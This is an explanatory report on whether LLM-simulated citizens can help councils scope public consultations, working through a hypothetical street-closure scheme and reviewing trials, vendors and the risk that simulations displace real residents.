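Showing residents the list first is quickest, and it is adequate for correcting facts. The receptionist at the clinic, for example, can say in two minutes whether taxis come from the north. But this approach cannot show what the list has missed. Pew Research Center finds that people answering an open question are much more likely to mention things that earlier questions raised. If residents add little, the simulation may have been thorough, or the list may have kept them from thinking of other concerns.

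Asking residents for their own concerns before showing them the list takes only a few more minutes and removes most of this problem. In *Eliciting People's First-Order Concerns*, Ferrario and Stantcheva favour open questions on policy because they avoid prompting people with options they would not have thought of. They recommend starting with a very broad question, moving to narrower ones, and using closed questions as a cross-check. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient's record may be wrong, and open questions at the start of an appointment can make the patient's medication list more accurate, according to UIC Today's *Open-ended questions improve accuracy of patient medication lists*.

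*What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?* (Geer, 1988) found that nearly everyone in a set of US political surveys answered the open questions, and that the few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question rather than unable to answer. This weakens the objection that open questions favour articulate people. Geer's later experiment, *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (1991), found that on balance the answers reflected what mattered to people. But people skip open questions more often than closed ones because writing an answer takes more effort than choosing one, according to Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*.

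The council can make the effort easier by asking a longer question. Kalton and Schuman describe experiments in which people reported more health problems when the question was slightly longer, even though the extra sentence added no information, perhaps because it gave them time to think. Residents would probably raise more concerns if the council replaced "Any concerns?" with "Think about an ordinary week on Chapel Street, and then about a bad one. What would change for you if the planters were there?"

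If residents give their own concerns before reading the list, the council can separate what they raised unprompted from what they only confirmed. It still can't tell whether someone confirmed a concern because the list reminded them of a real worry or because they were being polite. It also can't be sure that the list prompted a concern someone adds after reading it, since they might have thought of it anyway given a few more minutes.

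Only the two-group design measures how much the list steers people. The council would recruit one pool of residents, divide it at random, and show the list to one group. If 14 of the 40 people who saw the list mentioned emergency vehicles in a later discussion, and 3 of the 40 who didn't see it mentioned them, the list probably accounts for most of the difference. The answers from the group without the list are also evidence of what the simulation missed. This design needs twice as many people because half of them don't check the entries. Neighbours talk to each other, so the council should collect the open answers before anyone sees the list.

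The council could test whether residents agree automatically by adding a false concern to the list, such as "The bus that stops outside the clinic will need a new route" when no bus uses Chapel Street. A resident who confirms it is either not reading carefully or being agreeable.

Suppose the council now has a longer simulated list, of 60 concerns, and adds 14 false ones. Residents confirm 30 of the 60, but also 2 of the 14, or one in seven. If they confirm every genuine concern, and confirm baseless entries from the model as readily as the planted ones, the council can work out how many of the 30 to distrust. Call the number of baseless entries *b*. The genuine entries and a seventh of the baseless ones must add up to 30:

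(60 − *b*) + *b*/7 = 30

This gives *b* = 35. Residents will have confirmed about 5 of those 35, so only 25 of the 30 confirmed concerns are likely to be genuine.

With 14 planted entries, this figure is very rough, since one more tick would change it a good deal. It also doesn't identify the five. If the planted entries are sillier than the model's mistakes, residents will spot them more easily and the council will underestimate the problem. A planted entry may also turn out to be true. For example, a resident might point out that the day centre's minibus does stop outside the clinic every Thursday.

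A public body that plants false claims about its own scheme also risks starting rumours and losing trust. It should tell residents at the start that some entries are deliberately wrong, even though the warning will make them read more carefully than they otherwise would. When they have finished, it should tell them which entries were false.

None of these experiments took place in a public consultation, so we don't know how large the effects would be on Chapel Street. A sensible default would be to ask one group for their own concerns and then show them a seeded list, while asking a second group only the open question. A council with time for just one group should still ask for residents' own concerns before showing them anything.

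### Whom to ask

Checking the list requires people who would know whether each concern is true, rather than the random sample of the population needed for a survey that counts opinions. For Chapel Street, these are patients who find walking hard, the clinic's receptionist, taxi drivers, teachers, shopkeepers, the childminder and the ambulance service. The council will have to go to the waiting room and the school gate to find many of them.

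A random sample can easily miss a rare but serious concern. If a problem affects 2% of residents, a random sample of 40 has about a 45% chance (0.98^40) of including none of them. If none of the 40 residents mentions a concern, the council should therefore not take that as a rejection of it.

People who helped to make the list should not be asked to confirm it. The father whose interview was used to create Daniel would confirm that driving from the school to the nursery is a problem, but the council already had his account from the interview. In a two-group design, both groups should also come from the same pool of residents. If the council shows the list to its regular correspondents and asks people in the waiting room the open question, it will not know whether any difference in their answers comes from the list or from the choice of people.

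At least one opponent of the scheme should help word the list. Schuman (2012), in *Comment on David Moore's "What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us"*, recalls a medical research society that wanted a survey on the use of animals from pounds in research. He agreed to run it only if an opponent helped write the questions. The two sides settled all but two of their differences. For those two, he gave each side's wording to half the sample. The choice of wording made little difference in one case but clearly changed the result in the other.

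### Why residents should not vote on the list

It would be a mistake for the council to keep only the entries that most residents tick, even if nobody ticked anything automatically. Suppose 39 residents are happy to walk from the planters to the clinic and one, who has bad knees, is not. The 39 have said only that the distance is no trouble for them, which doesn't show that she is wrong about her knees. A bench might still be worth building, and she may be the only person who can say where it should go.

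Writing about attitudes to bike lanes in New York, Schuman objects to treating poll percentages as if they were "unofficial referenda", because so much depends on how the pollster asked the question and on what people know. Percentages from a resident check would be even less suitable for this use, since the council would have chosen the residents for what they know rather than to represent the town.

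The form should ask residents what they know about each entry and offer three answers: "This would affect me or someone I know, and here is how", "This is wrong, and here is why", and "I don't know". An entry would stay on the list if even one resident confirmed it and added a detail, such as a time of day or a place. Confirmations without a detail would not count, however many there were. Having to write a detail should discourage automatic agreement, but it will put off some people who have a real concern and little patience for forms. Staff could offer to write the details down for them.

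Residents who reject an entry should also give a reason. The shopkeeper who explained that deliveries come through the back lane gave the planners a fact they could check. If another shopkeeper says that his deliveries do come to the front, the council should visit in the morning to see, rather than count how many people agree with each of them. It should set aside entries that nobody confirms or disproves for someone who might know, such as the ambulance service.

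### Estimating what nobody has mentioned

Some concerns will be missing from the list, however carefully residents check it. If the council also asks people who have not seen the list to raise their own concerns, it can use a technique called capture-recapture to estimate how many concerns both methods missed.

The reasoning dates to at least 1787, according to *Population Size Estimation From Capture-Recapture Studies Using shinyrecap*, and became popular with ecologists for counting animals. They catch some animals, mark them and let them go, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. Researchers now apply the same arithmetic to two lists of names. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, for example, multiplies the number of deaths in one record by the number in another, then divides by the number that appear in both.

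For Chapel Street, the first list is the 30 simulated concerns that residents confirmed. The open round produces 40 concerns, of which 20 are among those 30. So the open round found two thirds of the confirmed concerns. If it also found two thirds of all the concerns that exist, then its 40 are two thirds of the total, which must be 60:

30 × 40 / 20 = 60

The council knows of 50 of these, because 30 and 40 make 70 and 20 appear twice. That leaves about 10 that neither method found. A formula in *Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* gives the missing number directly. It multiplies the concerns found only by the first method by those found only by the second, and divides by those found by both:

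| | Raised in the open round | Not raised in the open round |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed from the simulated list | 20 | 10 |
| Not confirmed from the simulated list | 20 | 10 × 20 / 20 = 10 |

The figure of 60 estimates how many different concerns there are, and chance alone makes it uncertain by about ten in either direction. It doesn't show how many residents hold those concerns or what the missing ten are.

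Automatic agreement makes the estimate too high. Suppose that five of the 30 confirmations were mere agreement, as the planted entries suggested. Residents raised the 20 shared concerns without prompting, so the five are probably among the other ten. Removing them changes the sum to:

25 × 40 / 20 = 50

The council now knows of 45 genuine concerns, and the number missing falls from ten to five. Without the planted entries, the council would have searched for concerns that may not exist.

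Matching errors also have a large effect on the estimate. Staff must decide whether "nowhere to sit" and "my mother can't stand for long" are the same concern. If they miss four of the 20 matches, the estimate rises from 60 to 75. *Estimating the size of the homeless adolescent population*, a study of seven Cambodian cities, describes the same risk with children whom the researchers counted twice without noticing. If staff match too generously and count 24, the estimate falls to 50. Two people should therefore do the matching separately, following a written rule, and compare results.

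The hardest problem is that some concerns are much easier to think of than others. The formula assumes that every concern has the same chance of appearing on a given list, and that appearing on one list does not make it more likely to appear on the other. But a language model and a resident will both think of parking. When both lists contain the same obvious concerns, the overlap is too large, which makes the estimate too small. In *Completeness of hepatitis, brucellosis, syphilis, measles and HIV/AIDS surveillance in Izmir, Turkey*, the equivalent is a severe case of disease, which doctors are more likely to report.

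The same totals of 30, 40 and 20 could easily arise on a street with 75 concerns:

| | Number that exist | Confirmed from the simulated list | Raised in the open round | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious concerns | 25 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Less obvious concerns | 50 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| All concerns | 75 | 30 | 40 | 20 |

Within each row, the two methods are independent and the formula gives the right answer. For the two rows together, it gives a total of 60 concerns. The council would think it had missed ten when it had missed 25, including 24 of the less obvious kind. A simulation was also least likely to find these, so the formula is most misleading about the concerns the council most needs it for.

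The two lists can also overlap because they share a source. If residents in the open round read the transport team's briefing first, they may pick up the same ideas as the model. They may also use a model to write their answers. AI-assisted writing is already widespread in politics and law, according to *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026). If ten residents ask a chatbot to help them object to a road closure, the council will partly be comparing one model's list with another's, and the large overlap will look like success. Asking people in person or by telephone would avoid most of this.

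The estimate can also be too high if the council holds its open round only among people whom the personas left out, because the two lists will then overlap little. The council cannot tell from two lists alone which error has occurred. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* quotes a warning that neither assumption can be tested directly. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* therefore recommends at least three sources. The council's third could be old complaints about the street, or interviews with clinic staff. It could then compare the estimates from each pair of lists. If one pair gave a much lower figure than the others, those two lists probably overlapped more than independent lists would.

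Because the estimate can go wrong in so many ways, it is more useful for deciding whether to keep asking than when to stop. A large number of missing concerns is a reason to hold another open round, once the council has ruled out automatic agreement and missed matches. A small number is only weak evidence that the lists are nearly complete, so if ten more interviews bring up eight concerns that are on neither list, the council should trust the interviews over the estimate.

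## What happened when simulated voices were tried with real people?

Researchers have tried simulated people with students, emergency planners and street designers, but they do not seem to have run a simulated first round before a real public consultation. The trial closest to a consultation took place in a student assembly at an American university.

### An assembly with empty chairs

Suyash Fulay and Deb Roy of MIT designed *The Empty Chair* after watching students at an earlier assembly struggle to play people unlike themselves. The name comes from a therapy technique in which an empty chair stands for someone absent.

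Fulay and Roy tried the tool with 19 students at a three-day assembly on how their university should cut its carbon emissions. The students had volunteered, were paid and already cared about sustainability. No university staff took part. Fulay and Roy thought this made the assembly a good test, because a one-sided group has the most to gain from hearing missing views.

In an hour-long session, delegates worked in four groups to draft questions for a panel of experts. They talked for the first half hour while the tool transcribed the conversation. Facilitators then used GPT-4o to invent three people whose views were missing from the transcript. Each had a job, an income, a political leaning and a life story, and the instructions required at least one to have little interest in sustainability. The invented people were often owners of small local businesses or members of the university's maintenance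 staff.

Delegates read out the biographies and chose one person to explore. The tool then showed what that person disagreed with in the conversation and what they thought the conversation had missed. The group discussed whether to take these points into account, and the facilitator could have the model write a question for the panel on that person's behalf.

Afterwards the delegates rated the exercise, apparently out of seven:

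| What delegates rated | Average |
|---|---|
| Sparking discussion of missing perspectives | 6.16 |
| Ease of use and clarity | 6.05 |
| Being engaging and thought-provoking | 5.83 |
| Usefulness overall | 5.61 |
| Usefulness of the generated questions | 5.42 |

How the delegates used the questions is better evidence than the ratings. Several simulated business owners had raised concerns about cost, and one generated question was about how the university could help small businesses become more sustainable without adding to their expenses. Two groups proposed panel questions about small businesses, one on whether they could afford such measures and one on how the university's policies would affect them. Fulay and Roy consider both clear variations on the model's suggestions.

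Delegates dropped most of the generated questions, saying that many were too general or repeated their own. This may be partly because the model's instructions were to keep questions "relatively general, not too specific to the background of the stakeholder". A planner could easily change that line. Discarding most of the suggestions also matters little if reading them takes a few minutes and one or two are good.

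The delegates had drafted their own questions first, which limited anchoring. But the trial had no control group, so nobody knows whether another half hour of ordinary conversation would have led them to small businesses anyway. Delegates' average self-reported empathy for people with different views on sustainability also rose, from 5.47 before the assembly to 6.11 after the session. But they had spent the rest of the day in other discussions, and Fulay and Roy do not credit the tool with the change.

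No one asked the people whom the model had portrayed, either. One student said that maintenance workers know more than the university's president about where waste occurs. That is a good reason to talk to the real maintenance workers on campus. The simulated one could draw only on GPT-4o's training and what students had said in the previous half hour.

Some delegates liked the biographies because they made a problem feel real. Another feared that the tool could stifle diverse voices by acting as "a poor substitute for actually bringing in diverse voices", and suggested that it list missing points without attaching them to invented people. According to the conference abstract of *The Empty Chair*, participants also doubted that models could portray different groups accurately, especially those already underrepresented.

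### When professionals believed the simulation

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a 16-month project with five officials from a university's emergency preparedness team, much longer than the half hour the delegates had with their simulated stakeholders. The simulated people moved around a stadium and sent one another messages, but they did not object to a plan. The project is still useful here because the paper records in unusual detail why the officials rejected one simulation and trusted another.

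| Simulated people | What the simulation covered | How officials responded |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Messages and rumours after a lockdown announcement | Doubted it because they could not check it |
| 500 | Students leaving a simplified stadium | Pointed out what was missing |
| 3,000 | Students and volunteer coordinators in the real stadium layout | Used recordings to train volunteers |
| Nearly 13,000 | Students, families and coordinators | Agreed that it matched an ordinary graduation ceremony |
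| Nearly 13,000 | The same crowd in severe weather or a bomb threat | Adopted two changes and sent a third for review |

The officials considered rumours a serious problem, but they had no good record of how rumours had spread in past emergencies, partly because people use private chat groups, so they could not judge whether a simulation was realistic. The researchers and officials therefore switched to simulating the annual graduation ceremony, which the officials had watched many times.

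The early versions of the simulation were useful partly because their mistakes prompted officials to point out what was missing. Every simulated student walked at the same speed, which led one official to ask about disabled people who would need the exit with a ramp. Another pointed out that each graduate would bring at least two relatives, who would be sitting elsewhere. The first official then added that families would arrange to meet at a landmark, such as the goalposts.

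Li, Das and Shirado call this the "fix-it" response, and say that such knowledge rarely came up in interviews. But the two people who made these remarks were not among the three officials interviewed at the start. They were the team's emergency specialists, and they might have said the same things if someone had asked them how a graduation crowd leaves. The effect is still plausible, and a resident check relies on something similar when a wrong entry prompts a resident to correct it.

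The officials also came to trust the simulation more than its accuracy justified. In late April 2025, they saw the version with 3,000 people and stopped questioning whether it was valid. They used recordings of it to train volunteers for that year's ceremony. In May, the researchers watched the real event and found that more than half of those attending were relatives and friends, whom the simulation and the training recordings had left out. The worst congestion was near the family seating.

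The researchers added the families. The new version reproduced the 20 minutes or so that people normally take to leave, and one official said this gave the team "some baseline trust". The team then felt able to explore emergencies. Starting with a familiar case is sensible, but matching how long a calm crowd takes to leave is weak evidence that the simulation shows how a frightened crowd would behave. Li, Das and Shirado acknowledge that they never observed people under a real threat.

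The officials first considered moving the volunteer coordinators, but this made little difference in the simulation. In severe weather, opening an unused exit in the north-west corner let 80% of the crowd leave in 23% less time. When an official proposed another exit behind the stage, the researchers tested it and found it less effective, so the team dropped the idea.

The team adopted separate procedures for different kinds of emergency and new training for coordinators on how to guide nearby and distant groups when a threat is in one place. The north-west exit went to a feasibility review. Nobody has tested whether any of this makes people safer. The team already revised its plans after major events, so it might have made some of the changes anyway.

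A council cannot watch residents react to a road closure before proposing it, but it could test its model on an old scheme, as Spangher and colleagues did with federal rules. That test would give officials some basis for trusting or distrusting a new list of concerns, though good results on one street would not guarantee the same on another.

Transport professionals accepted simulated cyclists much more quickly. In the *StreetDesignAI* study, 26 people (14 practising professionals, the rest academics and students) did two street-design tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with the new tool, in varying order. The tool showed how a street might look to a driver and to four types of cyclist, from "Strong and Fearless" to "No Way, No How". Users could change the width of a bike lane or add bollards, then see a picture of the result and new scores from each persona. The researchers had trained the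 model further on about 12,400 street ratings from 427 real cyclists to make the personas more realistic.

Participants rated the tool 4.04 out of five for helping them understand perspectives they had not considered, compared with 3.46 for ChatGPT (p = 0.031). They were also more inclined to use it at work (3.62 against 2.88, p = 0.025). Both differences were statistically significant, but the difference in how authentic the feedback seemed was not (p = 0.070).

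These results do not isolate the effect of the personas, because the tool also had structured controls, scores and side-by-side comparisons. Twelve of the 26 participants had earlier given the interviews that shaped its design, which may have made them more favourable to it. Participants' confidence in turning cyclists' needs into designs rose from 3.27 before the tasks to 3.81 after using ChatGPT and 4.19 after using the tool. The researchers compared each later score with the starting score, and only the rise after using the tool was statistically significant. They did not test the difference between the tool and ChatGPT.

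Nobody checked the personas' scores against real cyclists' opinions of the same streets, so the extra confidence may be unjustified. One participant planned to choose the cheapest design that the first three types of cyclist all scored above seven out of ten. That plan treats an unvalidated score as a measurement and ignores the most cautious group. Experienced cyclists also paid more attention to the "Strong and Fearless" persona, the one most like themselves, so the tool may have done little to correct the blind spot it was meant to address.

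The interviews do make a good case for getting comments earlier. One participant said that by the time the community responds, "the budget is allocated and the design is mostly fixed". Another, after using the tool, felt better prepared to anticipate objections and defend a design. But learning from a simulated objection gives residents a better street only if the planner changes the bike lane, rather than just writing a better defence of it.

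### Keeping real people as the source

Planners can also get early reactions from people who don't live in the area. In their Lausanne experiment, Hausladen and colleagues paid 200 people, mostly in the UK, to imagine living in a fictional city and vote on the redesign. About half read a web page with text and pictures, and the others got the same facts from narrated 360-degree video. Everyone could then talk to two chatbots. Flo answered factual questions, and Gustavo encouraged people to reflect on the plan. The chatbots helped people think about the plan, but the questions and criticisms came from the participants.

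Participants in pilot runs had already asked about the missing cost and timetable, so a few real people were enough to find that gap. The full experiment then showed how many people asked about it. Participants also raised practical points, such as whether the new trees would take root and whether anyone would collect the leaves.

People who read about the city's plan on a web page asked more questions outside the six topics it covered than people who watched the video, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). If the difference is real, the same pool of people could raise different gaps depending on how a council presents its plan.

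A city that tests its material on paid strangers avoids influencing the residents it will later consult. But strangers have nothing at stake. In the experiment, 97% of those who saw the video and 95% of those who read the page approved of the redesign, whereas most comments from Lausanne residents under newspaper articles about the real project were hostile.

Hausladen and colleagues think the design of comment sections explains part of the contrast, and people who comment online may well be angrier than their neighbours. However, the participants were not going to lose a parking space, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Paid online participants are therefore good at noticing what a leaflet leaves out, because that only requires reading it, but they tend to be too agreeable, as the simulated citizens do. The share of them who asked about cost is at best a rough guide to how many Lausanne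 residents would ask.

A second approach records real people and uses a model to find the relevant parts of the recordings. *Agora* (Ravi and colleagues, 2026), an MIT system unrelated to Cho and Wu's bus-network simulator of the same name, uses voice interviews with 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about hiring domestic or foreign workers. A user drafts a policy, and GPT-4.1 predicts how strongly each interviewee would support it, from 0 to 100%. Clicking on an interviewee plays 60 to 90 seconds of that person talking about their experiences and reasons. When the user edits the policy, the model updates its predictions and chooses new clips.

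In a randomised study, 44 students tried to write policies with as much predicted support as possible. One group had the full system. The other could see how support was distributed but could not learn who the people were or hear them speak. Both groups reached about 70 to 75% predicted support, but students who heard the voices rated their understanding of others higher, at 5.60 out of seven compared with 4.72. Their drafts also acknowledged opposing views more often, scoring 0.59 against 0.31 on a scale from zero to one.

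Students who didn't hear the simulated voices saw only percentages, so they couldn't respond to people's reasons. One described adding words that "kind of mask the meaning of the statement" to win support. Another compared the task to being a data analyst trying to maximise numbers. A student who did hear the voices learned that some opponents of a minimum-wage proposal worried about skilled workers' pay, and changed the proposal to set a higher floor for emergency workers.

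That is a reason to collect arguments before counting supporters, but the study did not compare recorded voices with invented ones. It also could not separate the effect of hearing a voice from the effects of reading a summary or knowing something about the speaker.

The recordings do not remove the risk of misrepresentation either. The model first predicts a person's position, then looks for clips that support the prediction. Ravi and colleagues checked the predictions against positions the interviewees had stated beforehand and found that the predictions were right 82% of the time on average. In the other 18% of cases, a listener could hear a person's own words arranged to support a view the person does not hold. Errors may be more common for a newly drafted policy that nobody asked the interviewees about.

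A council could apply the idea more simply by recording patients in the clinic waiting room, with their permission, and playing whole answers to the planners. With 20 recordings, it would hardly need a model to choose the clips.

### Did any consultation become more focused?

The last of the four claimed gains was a more focused consultation. Whether a meeting felt focused is a matter of opinion, so testing this claim requires something that can be counted.

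One measure is how much time people spend on contested points, which are those they still disagree about once they have the facts. Suppose residents spend 30 minutes of a 90-minute meeting about Chapel Street discussing whether an ambulance can get past the planters. If the council had asked the ambulance service beforehand and printed the answer, residents could have spent that time discussing the hours of closure. Researchers could record meetings and have two people classify each minute without knowing which meetings followed a simulation.

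Another measure is the number of valid concerns that first reach the council after it has published its draft. A good first round should reduce this number. A bad one that anchored residents to its list of concerns would reduce it too, so the count needs to include concerns from people who never saw the list. Counting should also continue after construction, when residents discover problems that nobody predicted.

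Researchers could also count changes to the plan, recording the date of each change and the concern behind it. Early changes are usually cheaper, so the timing matters as much as the total. But some changes may be unnecessary. A council might move the planters because of a concern Joan raised, then learn that no taxi approaches the clinic from the north.

No trial described here measured the first two. The emergency project comes closest to measuring the third, with two changes to procedures and one under review, though it involved no public consultation. Even with the simulation, the project team overlooked the families until after the volunteers' training.

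Two further experiments included the kind of comparison needed, but measured other things. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) had 746 people help divide a budget between AI safety priorities in three ways. In one, they joined a discussion themselves. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then spoke for them. In the third, a single model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone.

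Most people preferred to take part themselves, but being represented by an agent was more popular than the single model. It closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct discussion, and 82% of the gap in perceived fairness. But even in the direct discussion, each person's four companions were AI agents playing invented people, so the experiment does not show how either method compares with a meeting of residents.

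An earlier stage of the same project is more informative about contested points. Anthis and colleagues ran 1,000 discussions in which agents representing simulated people drafted rules for groups of AI agents. Every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. To get lasting disagreement, they had to switch the task to dividing a fixed budget, where more money for one priority meant less for another. A planner who used discussions like the first 1,000 to predict disagreements among residents could easily conclude that there would be none.

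When the agents had to divide a budget, those that were told to write longer messages or that spoke later moved the result closer to the preferences of the people they represented. A simulated discussion can therefore give one concern more weight than another for reasons unrelated to their merits.

The other experiment, *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), put 48 people into groups of four, each with three senior members and one junior. The groups made decisions with and without an AI system that raised counterarguments. Participants were more satisfied with the process and the outcome when they had the system, and the junior members benefited most. This suggests that such a system can make disagreement easier in a group where one person has little power. However, the groups were not discussing a public plan, and greater satisfaction does not mean they spent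 their time on the right questions.

| Trial | What researchers compared | What they mainly measured |
|---|---|---|
| *The Empty Chair* | No comparison group | Ratings and questions adopted |
| Li, Das and Shirado | No comparison group | Officials' reactions and changes to procedures |
| *StreetDesignAI* | The tool and ChatGPT | Users' ratings of their understanding and confidence |
| Hausladen and colleagues | Video and a web page | Recall, questions asked and votes |
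| Ravi and colleagues | The system with and without voices and profiles | Understanding of others and quality of drafts |
| Anthis and colleagues | Direct discussion, an agent and a single model | Satisfaction, fairness and changes of view |
| *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* | The same groups with and without AI | Satisfaction |

Researchers do not appear to have compared a simulated first round with ordinary scoping, in which staff might spend the same afternoon phoning the clinic, the school and the taxi firm. Without that comparison, a council cannot know whether the simulation produced any concerns that staff would not have learned about from ten phone calls.

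There also seems to be no comparison with role-play, even though it costs almost nothing. Fulay and Roy leave that comparison to future work. Students may have been poor at playing prepared characters, but planners who have worked in a town for years could be better at it, or could at least think of someone to call and ask.

The simplest alternative is a single prompt that asks a model to list likely objections, without personas. The *StreetDesignAI* study included a similar ChatGPT condition, but it measured designers' impressions, not what happened in a consultation. On federal rules, personas mostly made the lists longer and barely more precise. If a plain list led to equally good conversations with residents, the council would not need personas such as Joan.

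## Could simulated voices displace real participants?

Suppose a planner working on the Chapel Street draft has one free afternoon, which she had meant to spend talking to patients in the clinic waiting room. Because she now has a list of simulated patients' concerns, she stays at her desk and improves the plan's wording instead. The patients lose the only conversation the council was going to have with them, even though nobody decided to exclude them and the list may be a good one.

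Displacement means that real participants lose time, money, attention or influence because somebody used a simulation. It could happen in at least four ways. Money and staff time may move from public engagement to simulation. Officials may consult the public only after the plan is largely settled. They may treat a real person's late objection as already considered. They may also use the simulation to rehearse rebuttals instead of changing the plan. Nobody seems to have measured any of these, partly because few public bodies have said that they use simulated citizens.

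### Who uses synthetic audiences

The clearest government example comes from Singapore, where the government's technology agency, GovTech, describes a tool called Echo in *Before It Goes Public*. Echo's AI personas help public officers find blind spots in official messages before citizens see them. GovTech illustrates the problem with a British poster from January 2021 that urged people to stay at home. It showed women teaching children and cleaning while the only man relaxed on a sofa, and people took it as a message about gender roles. A persona might well have caught that. But Echo tests whether people will understand a message as officials intended, which is a much narrower question than whether they object to the policy behind it.

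Commercial use is easier to find. News UK built a tool that simulates groups of *The Times*'s readers, according to Research Live's *Electric Twin and The Times partner on synthetic audiences*. The tool runs on software from Electric Twin, a London company with unusually good connections to the UK's central government. Its founders are Ben Warner, formerly Boris Johnson's chief data adviser, and Alex Cooper, who helped set up the country's mass testing for COVID-19. IT Brief UK's *Simon Case joins AI startup Electric Twin ethics board* (2026) reports that Case, who led the civil service until 2024, now advises the company on ethics, and that the company has raised $14 million. The article names no client other than *The Times*.

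Warner would like the government to be a client too. In *Permission to go*, an interview with Government Transformation, he suggests that the energy department could use synthetic audiences to explore policy ideas and look for side effects. But he describes selling to government as a struggle with procurement frameworks and paperwork, and the interview mentions no government contract. On this evidence, former senior officials are trying to sell simulated audiences to Whitehall, which isn't known to be using them.

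The company's accuracy figures also need care. Government Transformation repeats a claim of 96% accuracy without explaining what the figure measures. *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) offers some outside support. It reports that a team led by researchers at the London School of Economics and New York University found Electric Twin's answers close to those of 7,755 people from seven online sampling services. However, Warner is a visiting senior fellow at the London School of Economics, according to Research Live's *Electric Twin raises $10m in funding round*, so it would help if researchers with no connection to him repeated the study. Answers that match online samples may also still differ from the public's, and *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith, 2026) found that synthetic surveys estimated American opinion poorly.

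Broader statements about adoption are mostly predictions. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) says governments are "increasingly turning to AI" to anticipate how communities will react, but it doesn't name any. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes simulated focus groups for political campaigns as "coming soon". Actual use may be higher than disclosed, because an official can try out a few personas on an ordinary chatbot without leaving a contract as evidence.

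### Money and staff time

eWEEK warns that synthetic consultation may gradually crowd out slower and messier engagement, especially when budgets are tight. It offers no figures, but the worry is plausible. A simulation takes minutes, while an afternoon in a waiting room takes an afternoon. Even Rountree and Gastil suggested that governments short of money might use simulations in place of advisory assemblies.

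A council cannot simply drop a consultation that the law requires, so it would probably first cut outreach that no law requires, such as phone calls to taxi firms, drop-in sessions and visits to the school gate. Planners learn such details as back-lane deliveries and a childminder's quarter-past-three school pick-up through these conversations.

Warner's own experience is a fair counterargument, because a simulation can't displace a survey that nobody was going to run. He recalls working in Downing Street on a plan for green industry, where officials had many questions and no survey data, and the answer was always that there was no time to get any. The Treasury has an even stronger reason to go without surveys, since Warner says it cannot test its policies in advance because they affect markets.

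But Warner also recalls that his team bought survey data on public behaviour during the first lockdown through emergency procurement, and that this was no longer possible by the second and third lockdowns. Ministers could have changed the purchasing rule that prevented it, but they might have felt less need to if they had already had a simulated answer. A cheap substitute could therefore keep real people out even if no existing survey lost funding, because officials would stop pressing for the survey they lacked. This is speculation, since nobody had such a substitute at the time, but it is a reason to look beyond cuts to existing budgets.

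### A plan that has already hardened

If planners revise a draft in response to personas before showing it to residents, residents get a plan that is harder to change than the original draft would have been. The planners have put more work into it by then, and may have costed the new version and shown it to councillors. They may also feel that it has already survived a round of criticism. The simulation brings real people in early if residents check the personas' list of concerns before the planners revise anything.

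Simulated citizens could also make a contentious plan look routine. In the test on federal rules, GPT-5-mini opposed provisions outright far less often than real commenters did. An official who relied on the model might expect some requests for clarification and fast-track the plan.

Sanchez (2026), in *What the data center votes mean for public engagement*, describes what can happen when officials fast-track a plan, though the case involved no simulation. In December 2025, officials in Palm Beach County, Florida, put a proposed data centre on the consent agenda, meant for quick items that nobody is likely to dispute. Residents objected and asked for "the real information". The following July, after a meeting of more than 12 hours, county commissioners rejected the project five to one. The developer's project manager said it had met every transparency requirement, but by October the public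 still did not know which company would have used the building.

Elsewhere, residents went around the planning process. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres and chose to limit development in 40. In a September count, 31 of the 38 measures then listed had qualified through citizens' petitions. Sanchez suspects that people petition for votes because the ordinary process looks closed to them. The places that held votes were presumably the angriest, so the results are weak evidence of opinion in general. More usefully for planners, Sanchez also points out that a yes-or-no vote can't settle noise limits, water sources or community benefits. Residents can argue about those details if they are involved early, but by the end they may only be able to stop the project.

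### "We have already considered that"

Suppose the council reads the candidate concern about emergency vehicles, decides to use planters that crews can unlock and move, and marks the entry as resolved. Three weeks later, an ambulance driver writes that getting out to unlock a planter would take a minute she may not have. An official sees the words "emergency vehicles", finds the entry on the list and replies that the council has already considered the matter, even though it never considered the delay she described.

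This mistake would be easy to make, because simulated lists match the subjects real people raise much better than the points they make. Most of GPT-5's claims about federal rules concerned a subject that real commenters had discussed but made a point that none of them had made. An official who compares new letters with such a list by subject will find that many seem to be covered already, even if the list misses their points. This will happen more often with longer lists.

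Nobody has studied whether officials do this. But the emergency planners in the stadium project stopped questioning their simulation once it looked realistic, and went on to train volunteers with recordings that left out the graduates' families. Some marketing encourages the same confidence. *Reading a Town Hall Before It Happens*, an article by Synthetic Users, a company that sells simulated research participants, promises officials that they can enter a public meeting "knowing which concerns are real". It calls the people who attend "the intense minority" and offers the synthetic version as a way to hear everyone else. An official who believed both claims would have a reason to discount what attendees said.

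### Rehearsing the answer

Synthetic Users also sets out a procedure for testing replies to objections. The official describes the proposal to a simulated population, asks whether each member supports it, and asks for their biggest concern. The official then shows them the strongest counter-argument and asks again. The company illustrates this with an imaginary transit agency that wants to raise its basic fare from $2.75 to $3.25. The counter-argument is that low-income pass holders will be able to apply for a discount:

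| Simulated group | Support before | Support after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily commuters | 31% | 44% | +13 |
| Occasional riders | 52% | 58% | +6 |
| Low-income pass holders | 12% | 19% | +7 |

The company makes clear that the run is illustrative and that the figures come from no real agency. But it misreads those figures in its commentary, describing pass holders as the group whose support changed least when occasional riders' support changed less. An official preparing for an angry meeting would rely on this kind of comparison.

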